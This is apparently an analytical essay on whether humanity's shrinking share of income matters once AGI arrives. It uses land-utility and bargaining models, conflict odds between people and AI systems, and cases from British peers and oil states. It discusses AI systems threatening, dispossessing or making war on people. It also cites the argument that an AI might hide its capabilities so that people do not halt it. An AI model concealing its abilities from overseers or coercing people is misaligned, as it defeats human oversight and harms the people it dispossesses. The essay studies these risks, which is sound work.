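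Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below what a worker needed to survive, because workers died and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. With AGI, the floor on wages is the cost of running a machine that does the same work, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett accepts the usual reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something and so will gain from trading with AI systems, but points out that a party can gain from trade and still not earn enough to eat.

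His probabilities are guesses, as he says, and they concern only wages. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have investments, state support and charity. His forecast is therefore compatible with the prosperous future he described to Dung, but people in that future would not owe their comfort to their work.

### Land

Income from capital can fail people too if the things they want don't become more plentiful. Suppose a person's well-being is

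utility = goods^(1 − *w*) × land^*w*

where goods are things that the economy can produce more of, and the supply of land is fixed. Someone with this utility function spends a fraction *w* of their income on land. If everyone spends the same fraction, AI systems included, each party's part of the land equals its part of income.

In the 90-to-200 example, the human part of the land therefore falls from 90% to 10%, a ninth of what it was, while the goods that people can buy grow by a factor of 2.22. Their utility changes by a factor of

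2.22^(1 − *w*) × (1/9)^*w*

This is greater than 1 only if *w* is below about 0.27. People who spend a fifth of their income on land have gained, and people who spend a third have lost, though both can buy more than twice as many goods. The general threshold is

*w** = ln *g* / (ln *g* − ln *s*)

where *g* is the growth in the produced goods that people can buy and *s* is their new share divided by their old one.

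If the economy's output of goods grows by a factor *G*, then *g* = *s* × *G*, and the change in utility simplifies to *s* × *G*^(1 − *w*). When *w* is 0, this is *s* × *G*, the growth in what people can buy, so only the absolute measure matters. When *w* is 1, it is *s*, so only the relative measure matters. Between 0 and 1, *w* determines how much growth people need to make up for a smaller share.

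| Fraction of income spent on land | Utility after the 90-to-200 change (before = 1) | Output growth needed to break even at a 10% share | Output growth needed to break even at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.22 | 9 times | 90 times |
| 10% | 1.65 | 11 times | 148 times |
| 20% | 1.22 | 16 times | 277 times |
| 30% | 0.90 | 23 times | 619 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 81 times | 8,100 times |

If the fixed resource has the 10% weight that Korinek and Suh give it, people are much better off in the example. When people's own share is 1%, ninety-fold growth would keep their purchases level, but it is not enough if they also want housing. If the fixed resource's weight is 20%, they need three times that growth.

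The same calculation applies to energy and raw materials, to the extent that their supply can't grow. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to outcompete people for these resources, making necessities harder to afford even as total output grows. In their account, the low cost of thinking might also make entertainment and drugs abundant. In Barnett's example, a large enough population of AI systems could bid up the price of land until a person's wages no longer paid for a meal. Both accounts describe the lower rows of the table. People lose capacity as their share falls if growth is too slow, or if too much of what they need comes in a fixed quantity.

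### Positional goods and contests

Besides land, growth also can't multiply positional goods, which the economist Fred Hirsch described in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Their supply is limited by their nature, or their value to one person depends on how much others have. For example, a degree that gets its holder to the front of a queue for jobs loses that advantage once everybody has one.

Trammell lists "contest goods" of this kind, including weapons, cybersecurity, marketing and legal services. If the side that spends more on lawyers tends to win, a person with 2.22 times as much to spend on a lawsuit is worse off than before when the AI-run company on the other side has 180 times as much. The ratio matters for such goods, as it does for land, so they belong in *w*. But if both sides can afford enough lawyers to bring out the facts, extra money makes little difference and the better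 case wins.

The human share can matter in this way only in contests that AI systems enter. If people compete for the best table at a restaurant that admits only people, the outcome depends on how income is divided among them, not on whether humanity holds 90% of the world's income or 1%.

In a debate about poverty, one side defined it as lacking certain basic goods, and the other as falling behind the standards of one's society. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) that poverty has an absolute core, which lies in what people are able to do, or their "capabilities". The income or goods a person needs for a given capability can differ between societies, so having less than others can leave someone absolutely less able to do something. Sen gives the example of a person who wants a quiet beach and has no wish to outdo anyone, but who may be able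 to enjoy one only by knowing about it when others don't.

In an essay on Sen's approach to poverty, Peacock picks out two social capabilities that Sen thought essential: appearing in public without shame and taking part in the life of the community. He argues that, on this view, people can even be both affluent and poor, which seems contradictory only if poverty means a lack of money.

The worked example can illustrate Sen's point. Suppose that taking part in public life costs people 5 of their 90 units, for clothes, transport, a phone and sometimes a lawyer. If the cost rises in line with their own income, it becomes 11 units and they have 189 left for everything else, compared with 85 before. But if AI systems set the standard, because courts, employers and officials now expect everyone to use equally capable agents, the cost might rise in line with total output. It would then be 100 units,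 leaving people with 100, and most of their gain would be gone. If the cost had started at 10 units, it would now take all 200.

Sen's argument treats a low share of income as a possible cause of lost capacity. It doesn't support the view that share matters for its own sake, and the claim that a shrinking share is harmless as long as capacity grows can survive it. A society could prevent the loss by giving everyone a capable agent, even while their share of income kept falling. But income, even corrected for inflation, is poor evidence for the claim, because it may miss a rise in the cost of doing the same thing.

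### What would break the derivation

The threshold of 0.27 rests on assumptions that could fail in either direction.

The utility function assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and other goods, so people spend a constant fraction of their income on land however rich they become. If the elasticity is 0.5, people can't easily make up for lost land with more goods, and the threshold falls to about 6%. Someone who initially spends 10% of their income on land then ends up 23% worse off, rather than 65% better off as in the table, and their spending on land rises to 69% of their income. With an elasticity of 2, the threshold is 42%. Farmers have learned to grow far more food on each acre, as Trammell notes, which suggests that land is fairly easy to replace given time. The land under a particular city is probably harder to replace.

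Neither version includes a minimum. If people needed at least 15% of the world's farmland to feed themselves, no quantity of other goods would compensate for having only 10%.

AI systems may also spend a larger or smaller share of their income on land than people do. Suppose people receive a tenth of all income and spend 20% of it on land. If AI systems spend only 5% of their income on land, people would hold 31% of the land. If AI systems spend 40%, because they need sites for data centres and solar panels, people would hold 5%. A forecast of human income doesn't show how much AI systems will spend on land, which depends on what they are trying to do.

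The supply of useful land and energy could also grow, and Restrepo expects AGI to expand it. In the example, people lose 10% of their utility at a *w* of 0.3, and 40% more usable land would be enough to offset that loss.

The formula also treats the 200 units as more of the same goods that people bought with the 90. If some of the goods are new, such as a cure for dementia, the comparison understates the gain. Many people would give up a lot of land for such a cure, as Trammell's Mongolians might have given up a large herd for a hospital.

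Ownership can change the result most. When everyone spends 30% of their income on land, landowners receive 30% of all income as rent. If people still own 90% of the land, their rent comes to 27% of the world's income. If they also receive a tenth of the remaining 70%, the human share is 34%, well above the 10% in the example. People would then rent out some of their land to AI systems, buy far more goods and end up with about three times their original utility, rather than losing 10% as in the table. For the human share to fall to 10%, people must have sold or lost at least two thirds of the land.

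Restrepo relies on the same point in a footnote. He concedes that scarce land could hold wages down, but argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may be true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant owns no land and pays the higher rent. Owners keep their advantage only while they don't sell and their title to the land holds.

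## How a small share affects bargaining

A legal title to land protects its owner only while nobody able to take the land would gain by doing so. Suppose AI systems could take people's land by force, but would suffer losses in doing so. Both sides would then do better to settle, and the terms would depend on each side's fallback, which is what it could expect to get if they failed to agree.

### Dividing what a conflict would destroy

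The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950. The parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. When they divide a fixed total and have equal bargaining weights, the product is largest if both gain the same amount, so each side gets its fallback plus half of what agreement saves.

Suppose people and AI systems are equally strong and have 100 units to split. A conflict would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80, so each side could expect 40 on average from fighting. If they agree instead and split the 20 units saved equally, each side gets 40 + 10 = 50.

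Suppose the total grows to 2,000 while people's chance of winning a conflict falls to 5%. If a conflict would still destroy 20%, the winner would take 1,600, so people's fallback is 80 and the AI systems' is 1,520. Agreement saves 400, and people get half of that on top of their fallback, or 280. Their share has fallen from 50% to 14%, but they have more than five times as much as before.

If a conflict would destroy almost nothing and people have a 2% chance of winning it, they get only about 40, which is less than they started with even though the total is twenty times larger.

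Both results come from one formula, in which *p* is people's odds of winning and *c* is the fraction that a conflict would destroy:

human share = *p* + *c* × (½ − *p*)

The table shows what people get from a total of 2,000.

| People's odds | Conflict destroys nothing | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 208 | 240 | 360 |
| 5% | 100 | 109 | 145 | 280 |
| 2% | 40 | 50 | 88 | 232 |
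| 0% | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |

People need 2.5% of the total to match their original 50. If conflict would do a lot of damage, they easily get more than that even with terrible odds of winning, so a shrinking share doesn't harm them. If conflict would do little damage and their odds are poor, growth doesn't help them much, because they can't keep what it produces.

In the bottom row, people who are certain to lose still get 200 units if a conflict would destroy 20%. This result depends on the equal bargaining weights. An AI side that was more patient, or better at committing to a tough offer, might keep nine tenths of what an agreement saves by avoiding conflict. People with 5% odds would then get 120 instead of 280, and people with 2% odds would get 72 instead of 232. If the AI side kept all the savings, people would get only their fallbacks of 80 and 32.

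*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues against relying on mutual benefit, because bargaining guarantees each side only its fallback, meaning what it would have without an agreement. People's fallback may be worse than what they had before AI, since a stronger party can take things from them as well as withhold its help. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, and still leave people worse off than if they had never met the AI systems.

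People would usually already own property, so the AI systems would first have to decide whether to threaten them. If people have a 5% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy 20% of everything, the AI systems expect to get 76% of the original total by fighting, so they gain nothing from it as long as people hold no more than 24%. If people have a 2% chance and the conflict would destroy 1%, the limit is about 3%. According to the political scientist Robert Powell (1996), the probability of war depends on the gap between the existing division and the distribution of power. On this view, people with a 5% chance of winning are in more danger if they own 90% of the land than if they own 20%.

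### Where the odds come from

Economists describe the odds with contest functions, which turn the resources that each side commits into a chance of winning. The survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya covers their use in sports, lobbying and war. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families. In the ratio form, people's odds are

*p* = *H*ᵐ / (*H*ᵐ + *A*ᵐ)

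where *H* is what people commit, *A* is what the AI systems commit, and *m* sets how decisive an advantage is. Suppose each side commits everything it has, with people holding 200 units and AI systems 1,800. People's odds are 25% if *m* is ½, 10% if it is 1, and 1.2% if it is 2. Only the ratio counts, so the odds would be the same if people held 10 units and the AI systems 90. In this form, the relative measure settles the odds and growth has no effect on them.

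In the difference form, the odds depend on the gap between the two commitments:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*A* − *H*)))

Here *k* plays the role that *m* did. Hirshleifer often sets it at 0.04. If people have 10 units against 90, their chance of winning is then about 4%. If they have 200 against 1,800, it is practically zero, because the gap has grown from 80 to 1,600 although the human share is still 10%. Growth that leaves every share unchanged can therefore nearly eliminate the weaker side's chance of winning, unless *k* falls as the economy grows.

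The difference form also favors a weaker side by letting it keep part of the prize even if it commits nothing, whereas under the ratio form it would lose everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units and the second commits none, yet the second keeps 6.7% of the prize, because taking the rest would require the first side to commit more than the rest is worth to it. The share a weaker side can keep without resisting shrinks as the stronger side values the prize more. If the prize were worth 4,000 to the first side, it would commit about 127 units and leave only 0.6%.

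Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit fights on open ground with full information and weapons that don't lose effectiveness. He expects the difference form to fit fights where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. AI systems that see most of what happens and don't tire would push a contest towards the ratio form, in which people lose everything if they commit no resources to the contest.

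The contest function also determines whether a small share shrinks further. Suppose people hold 200 of 2,000 units and both sides would commit everything to a conflict. If *m* is 1, people's chance of winning equals their share, and the AI systems never gain by attacking, however little a conflict would destroy. If *m* is 2 and a conflict would destroy 20%, people also keep their 200. But if *m* is 2 and a conflict would destroy only 2%, a threat brings people down to 44 units without any fighting. Their chance of winning is then much lower, so a second threat brings them down to 21, about a tenth of what they started with. After that, the AI systems gain nothing from further threats.

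### The debate about absolute and relative gains

International relations scholars argued over a similar question in the 1980s and 1990s. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states care mainly about their absolute gains and so can often cooperate. Structural realists, notably Joseph Grieco, held that states worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more may later be a stronger enemy.

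Each camp seemed to assume something different about what states want. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) offered a model in which the difference comes from the constraints states face. Its states want only to do as well as they can for themselves, but one may be able to turn a relative gain into a military advantage. Whether they worry about relative gains depends on how much they would lose by fighting. If they would lose too much for fighting to be worthwhile, a state can let its partner gain more. If they would lose little, the state that gained less may be attacked, and cooperation breaks down.

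The bargaining formula reproduces this result. Suppose people hold 200 units and AI systems 800, and a trade deal would raise these to 300 and 2,700. People would have 50% more, but their share would fall from 20% to 10%. Let *m* be 2. If a conflict would destroy 20% of all units, the AI systems have no reason to threaten people whether or not they sign, so people should sign and get 300 units. If a conflict would destroy only 1%, the AI systems will threaten people in both cases, and people end up with 63 units if they refuse the deal and 51 if they sign it. They should then refuse, even though they care only about how much they have.

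The absolute view is right about deals between parties that can't gain by attacking each other. When they can, the relative view is right, so even someone who cares only about absolute measures has to track relative ones.

In Duncan Snidal's model, also from 1991, relative gains impede cooperation between two rivals but matter much less when there are more parties, since a state that falls behind one partner may gain on others or find allies. If all AI systems acted together, people would be in the two-party case. If there were many rival AI systems, the situation would be more like the case with many parties.

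In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist case. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of concern about relative gains, possibly including prestige and the fear that force will later become less damaging to those who use it. That fear matters a great deal for AI, because a division of gains agreed while conflict is very damaging stays in place when conflict becomes less so.

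*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post on the debate, objects that in a bargain all gains are relative, because two parties dividing a dollar can't both get more of it. That is true of any single division, but the size of the total also matters, since the 14% of 2,000 in the first example is worth more than the 50% of 100. The post is more persuasive when it credits Powell's later work with showing that scholars had treated concern about relative gains as a cause when it is largely an effect of the security environment.

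### Barnett's case: trade is cheaper than war

Barnett expects people to live comfortably on under 1% of world income, partly because, as he argues in the comments on Leong's post, war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational parties who are well informed and can negotiate. He thinks this has little to do with the parties' values, since economists routinely model people as having no concern for strangers and the models still don't predict constant war. He adds that most people he asks expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming far more powerful. He sees no good reason to treat AI systems differently.

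The formula supports his central point. As long as a conflict would destroy something, both sides prefer some settlement to fighting, whatever the odds. But a forecast of peace is compatible with almost any terms. If people have a 2% chance of winning and a conflict would destroy 1% of the total, the peaceful settlement gives them 50 units out of 2,000.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein also doubts that the model applies when one side is vastly stronger. That side would lose almost nothing in a conflict, and nobody models the strategic relations between people and the ants whose hills they step on. He therefore limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power.

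Bales gives several reasons why AI systems might still lose a lot by using force against people, at least for a while. People would probably retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the attacker down, and would use whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even less sophisticated systems might narrow the gap in power. If no single AI system had a decisive advantage, people could ally with some against others. An AI system that wanted human labour could pay for it, and one that feared human interference could trade with people, since a war would disrupt the trade. Such a system might need to keep people away from only a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now.

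Some of these reasons conflict. Alliances require several powerful AI systems, but Bales suggests that trade might do most to keep the peace in a world with just one advanced AI. He cites Martin and colleagues (2008), who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each partner becomes easier to replace. People would have more possible allies in a world of many AI systems, but any one system would have less to lose by fighting them.

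Bales also warns that peaceful methods can still give one side power over the other. Critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions (the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund) and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties this way. AI systems could do the same with loans and contracts.

### What law could protect

Barnett also argues that law could protect people living among stronger AI systems, as it already protects them among stronger groups of people. Everyone alive today is far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, which could easily take their possessions. Most people don't live in fear of this because legal institutions protect them. Retired people, for example, keep their homes and savings although they no longer work.

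One reply is to ask what people would have to trade once machines can do almost everything better. Barnett answers that they would own land, businesses and investments. Whether that lasts depends on how fast each side's wealth grows. Suppose people own 90 units of capital and AI systems own 10, and all of it earns 8% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend half of what they earn. After 100 years, people's capital has grown fiftyfold, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to 17%. On the absolute measure they are much better off, provided the law still protects their property when they own such a small share of the total.

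Another reply concerns who would enforce that law. Chimpanzees could not have drawn up a legal code that kept people out of their forests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Barnett, because people would write the rules before AI systems surpass them, a chance chimpanzees never had. But the rules would have to keep working afterwards. The police and court staff who protect pensioners expect to grow old themselves, but AI enforcers would not.

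In the bargaining example, a law is a penalty that lowers the stronger side's fallback. If people have a 2% chance of winning a conflict that destroys nothing, they get 40 of 2,000 units. If other parties would fine the AI systems 200 units for attacking, the AI systems' fallback drops from 1,960 to 1,760, and people get 140. People gain half of the penalty without anyone having to impose it. If nobody believes that the enforcers will act, people get only 40.

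In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people may still leave them resources because it depends on what they supply or because they could damage it in a conflict. If, for example, AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands, people need 5% of all resources to live as well as before AI. The AI will leave them that much only if the fraction of its output that depends on people, plus the fraction it would lose in a conflict, is more than 5%. If those fractions are 3% and 1%, people end up worse off than before. If AI made resources 50 times as productive, people would need only 2%, and the same 4% could be enough.

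The outcome therefore depends on whether growth lowers the share people need faster than AI's growing independence lowers the share they can demand. Mohseni explicitly assumes that both kinds of human leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. AI's dependence on people might not end if new tasks for them keep appearing. He also grants that an AI might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking what they own or outbidding them for land and energy.

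He argues that once humans have lost their leverage, laws must be enforced either by another AI, whose concern for people then matters, or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. That seems right if all AI systems would gain from robbing people, but it is less clear if they need the same courts to protect them from one another. Barnett expects many AI systems to have a stake in preventing any takeover, and a court that let one of them rob humans might worry the others. The protection would last only as long as the AI systems couldn't agree to exclude humans from it.

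Even where AI systems depend on people, few individuals may benefit. In another of Mohseni's results, if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. A company that is the only supplier of an essential chip has leverage, while a million interchangeable technicians have none unless they bargain together. The formula treats people as a single party, so it overstates most individuals' bargaining power.

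### Disagreement about the odds

The example assumes that both sides know the odds. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, challenged this in his exchange with Barnett. Suppose AI systems think they have a 99% chance of winning a war, and people think their own chance is 50%. Each side will refuse any settlement worse than what it expects from fighting. With 2,000 units at stake and 20% destroyed by war, the AI systems want at least 1,584 and people want at least 800. These add up to more than 2,000, so no deal is acceptable to both. With these beliefs, a settlement is possible only if war would destroy at least about a third of what is at stake.

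The more a war would destroy, the more either side can overestimate its chance of winning and still settle. If the AI systems correctly put their chance at 95% and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, people can put their own chance as high as 30% and still settle. If war would destroy 1%, they can put it no higher than 6%.

Barnett accepted that human irrationality could cause such a war, and thought it plausible (more than 10% likely) but not the default. He replied that people are already irrational about one another, yet most are not at war at any given time, so it isn't obvious why making one side more rational would make things worse. Dai answered that past wars teach people roughly how strong other people are, and there have been no wars with AI systems to learn from. He added that economists still disagree about what causes wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a standard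 work on the subject, Fearon does count disagreement about relative power among the few explanations that address why leaders fail to reach a settlement.

Goldstein, whose paper drew partly on a comment thread between Barnett and Dai, lists further obstacles to agreement about the odds of victory. Benchmark scores don't translate into those odds, nobody can read an AI system's plans from its internals, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they can only imagine AI systems as obedient tools. He recommends war games and better measurement of AI capabilities, which would help with honest mistakes but not with deliberate concealment. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI may have a reason to hide what it can do.

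### Promises the stronger side can break

Dai thought a more likely cause of war was the lack of any assurance that both sides would trust. If people agree to peace, how do they know that the AI systems won't dispossess them later, when they are stronger? He expected people to become almost pure consumers, producing little compared with what they use, and pointed out that such classes have often lost their property or their lives, as landlords did after communist takeovers. (Landed aristocrats and the citizens of oil states are gentler examples.)

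A repeated relationship normally makes promises easier to keep, since a party that cheats loses future trade. This incentive depends on the relationship continuing, and according to the blog post on relative gains, a repeated game is fundamentally different when one side can eliminate the other.

Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides would prefer some peaceful division, because the side gaining power cannot commit to honoring it later. Suppose people and AI systems are equally strong today and have 100 units to split. People know that by the time there are 2,000 units, their chance of winning a war will have fallen to 5%. Peace gives them 50 units now and 280 later. If they fight now, they have an even chance of winning 80% of everything in both periods. If the human winners could reach the 2,000 without the AI systems, fighting would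 be worth an average of 840 units, with 40 now and 800 later. Even if the AI side handed over all 100 units today, peace would be worth only 380. To make peace worth more than fighting, the AI side would have to promise people a much larger part of the later total, and nothing would make it keep that promise.

This temptation disappears if the growth depends on the AI systems. If people who won a war could reach only 300 units by themselves, fighting would be worth 160 in total and peace 330. People should then accept a shrinking share, because a war to preserve it would prevent most of the growth.

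The remedies aim to make the later promise believable. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would slow the shift, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that both sides have more trade to lose. Mohseni thinks such rights will support trade only while AI systems gain more from trading than from defecting. He favours devices that bind AI systems to future terms, though he concedes that these would have to work on systems that may eventually outthink the enforcers. People would have to bargain over the terms of such a device, so they would get better terms at 50% odds than at 5%.

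## Two historical tests: landed aristocrats and citizens of oil states

No human population has had to bargain with stronger AI systems, but some groups have lost most of their share of wealth or power to other people. The British landed aristocracy and the citizens of states that depend on oil revenue are especially useful examples because researchers can track each group's share separately from its absolute position.

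### Three lessons from the same aristocrats

Barnett cites aristocrats to defend peaceful human disempowerment. He argues that the Industrial Revolution reduced their influence but did not necessarily make individual aristocrats worse off, since other people's gains did not have to come at their expense.

Other writers on AI treat the same history as a warning to anyone who expects people to stay in charge by owning the machines. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's capital and control of its politics. But the fastest growth came from factories, canals and railways, and much of it went to newcomers who started with one mill or mine and reinvested the profits. Landowners could not buy a share of every new firm, because many needed little outside money. Those who did invest knew far less about the firms than the people who ran them.

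David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, went further in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said that, as far as he understood it, the aristocrats mostly missed out on the new wealth and ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms".

The warning is compatible with Barnett's argument, because a class can lose control of an economy while its members live well. Duvenaud's claim is harder to reconcile with Barnett's argument. We can check that claim against records of what aristocrats owned.

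### What peers left when they died

Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, gathered the available probate grants of Britain's hereditary peers, which state the value of what each peer left at death. They extended the work in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024), which covers 3,074 of the 4,014 peers who died in that period. They converted each sum into modern money in two ways. One adjusts for retail prices, so a fall means that peers became poorer. The other adjusts for national income per person, so a fall means that peers' wealth grew more slowly than average income.

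The probate records show that peers' wealth rose in real terms and kept pace with average incomes, even though farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late 1800s and early 1900s. Historians had usually dated the aristocracy's decline from the agricultural depression of the 1870s. F. M. L. Thompson, for example, wrote that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, sometimes by half.

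In an article for The Conversation, the two researchers report that peers' mean wealth later fell from over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million, both in today's money. The lowest annual figure was about £1.5 million, in 1971. Their wealth recovered from the 1980s and eventually returned to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to average incomes.

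| Period | Peers' wealth in real terms | Peers' wealth relative to average income | Whose claim fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870s to the First World War | Rose | Roughly steady | Neither, as peers lost nothing on either measure |
| Interwar years to the 1970s | Fell steeply | Fell further | Duvenaud's, though "a little" is too mild |
| 1980s to 2018 | Returned to Victorian levels | Stayed below Victorian levels | Barnett's |

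Someone who inherited a title in 1925 therefore had a very different experience from someone who inherited in 1985. Barnett's claim is right if we compare only the two ends of the series, but several generations of peers lived in between. Most of them were still rich, as the median peer left more than £1 million in every decade.

Bond and Morton date serious decline from the Second World War in their earlier paper and from just after the First in their later one. The dates differ partly because the Crown kept giving peerages to businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed families. Bond and Morton found that these newcomers hid the older families' losses between the wars. The later paper also sorts peers by the year they took their title, which gives a break in 1922, while sorting by year of death gives one in 1935.

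The records also have gaps. They include only about 19 grants a year, so one great fortune can move the average. The highest annual mean, £70.5 million, is for 2016, the year the sixth Duke of Westminster died. The records omit trusts and gifts made during a peer's life, which became more common as taxes rose. The economic historian Neil Cummins estimates that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the measured decline among the richest Britons up to 1992. Bond and Morton also leave out settled land, which the holder could not freely sell and which included many of the great estates. That makes their finding of no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices less surprising. They reply that settled land produced income, which became the heir's personal wealth.

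### Taxes, servants and the House of Lords

These figures give only limited support to the warning that owners of old capital lose out to owners of new capital. Peers' wealth moved almost one for one with the average wealth of the richest 1% of Britons, a group that included industrialists. That group's share of national wealth fell from about 70% at the start of the twentieth century to under 20% in the early 1980s, so total wealth had to grow at least 3.5 times for the richest 1% to keep what they had. *Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins 2021), a study of 60 million English death and probate records, found that this levelling stalled in mid-century and reached only the top 30% of the wealth distribution, so the very rich mostly lost ground to the fairly rich.

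Bond and Morton attribute the decline mainly to war and taxation. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 20% to 40% in 1920, to 65% by 1941 and to 80% by 1950. Peers who took their titles just after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less on average in real terms, and over £57 million less on the measure that tracks average incomes. If a family paid the top rate on everything it owned each time its head died, every 30 years, its fortune would have to grow by 1.7% a year after spending to keep its size at a 40% rate, and by 5.5% at an 80% rate.

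The aristocrats lost the power to block such taxes in 1911. Until then, the House of Lords, where the hereditary peers sat, could reject any bill. In the RAND model's terms, every decisive coalition for a new law had to include a majority of the Lords. After the Lords rejected the budget of 1909, the Parliament Act of 1911 ended their veto over money bills and let them delay most others for only about two years. An Act of 1949 cut that delay to one year, and another in 1999 removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the House. Bond and Morton also attribute the aristocracy's loss of influence partly to the growth of new political parties.

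So peers lost a power that probate grants don't record, and less than a decade later they faced the taxes that shrank their fortunes. Losing a share of political power seems to have led to an absolute loss here. However, Bond and Morton cite research by Scheve and Stasavage (2015) showing that other countries also raised taxes on the rich after the First World War, partly to compensate everyone else for their sacrifices, so keeping the veto might only have delayed the taxes.

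The recovery in real wealth also overstates what a modern peer can do with it. Retail prices are a poor guide to the cost of running a country house, because servants' wages tend to rise with average incomes. If average incomes grow fivefold while a family's real wealth stays the same, the family can buy as much bread as before but only about a fifth as many hours of a footman's work. The historian M. L. Bush thought that heavy taxation and a shortage of servants ended the traditional aristocratic way of life around the Second World War. But a modern peer can buy antibiotics and a flight to New York, which no Victorian could. Whether he can do more than his great-great-grandfather depends on how much he values servants compared with modern goods like these.

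### Rivals who were human

Having human rivals helped the aristocrats in ways that people could not expect of AI systems. For one, the rivals could join the aristocracy. The Wills family, for instance, made its money in tobacco, acquired a peerage and bought country houses and estates across Somerset and Gloucestershire. New members like these kept up the average wealth of the peerage while older families fell behind, but humanity can't raise its own average wealth by admitting AI systems.

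The industrialists also needed labour, so the country had a reason to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read, and workers could use their position to win higher wages and a vote. An aristocrat who lost an estate still lived in a society that served humans, and could get a job in it. Cannadine, a historian of the aristocracy, describes some peers who became much like other upper-middle-class professionals. If AI systems could do all the work, a person who lost their capital would have no job to fall back on.

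The difference in speed also weakens the comparison, though it could help or hurt people. Peers had generations to sell land and buy shares, while people might have only years to move their wealth into whatever kind of capital AI makes valuable. But faster growth makes up for a lost share sooner. If the economy grows by 1% a year, a group whose share falls from 70% to 20% needs about 126 years to regain its original wealth. At the 18% a year that Korinek and Suh project after full automation, it would need less than eight.

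Duvenaud mostly worries that owners might lose their claim on the growth. He expects any surviving human owners to resemble a "useless head of state" in a machine economy that they neither run nor understand, so their property rights would be uncertain. He admits that he has no decisive argument against people living on a small rent forever, and that keeping them alive would be cheap.

### Oil money and democracy

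Oil states test a different part of the problem, because their citizens can have rising incomes even though the state depends little on what they produce. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state because it lives on rents, meaning income from selling a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. A government that doesn't need taxes has less reason to give its citizens a say, and it can use the resource money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

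The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known statistical test in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, and he proposed three reasons. Governments with oil money can tax less and spend more, they can pay for more repression, and their citizens may not move into the kinds of work and education that tend to lead people to demand democracy.

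Comparing countries in this way has a serious weakness. Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, and another scores 8 throughout and never finds any. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by six points, although the first country's score didn't change when it found oil. That country may have been autocratic for reasons of history or geography that the researcher didn't measure.

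Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this problem by following countries over time. Their data ran from 1800 to 2006, and they used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself and so controls for anything about it that doesn't change. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. In a 2008 draft, they had already reported the same result for both oil and minerals.

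A null result within countries does not fully settle whether oil hinders democracy. If an oil country's democracy score stays at 2 while a similar neighbour without oil rises from 2 to 8, oil may have kept the first country from democratising. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by specifying what would have happened without the resource, which requires assumptions. Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data and argued that oil became an obstacle to democratic transitions only after the 1970s, when governments in many producing countries took control of the revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, a data set that goes back to 1800 includes many decades in which the oil money went to someone other than the state.

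The two sides also measure different things. Oil could lower a country's score for democracy, or it could make an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, and a study can find one effect without the other. Many of the studies that Andersen and Ross defend concern autocracies that stay autocratic, which has no direct bearing on what would happen to an established democracy. On that question, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy beforehand did not. In a later review, Ross writes that many puzzles remain unresolved.

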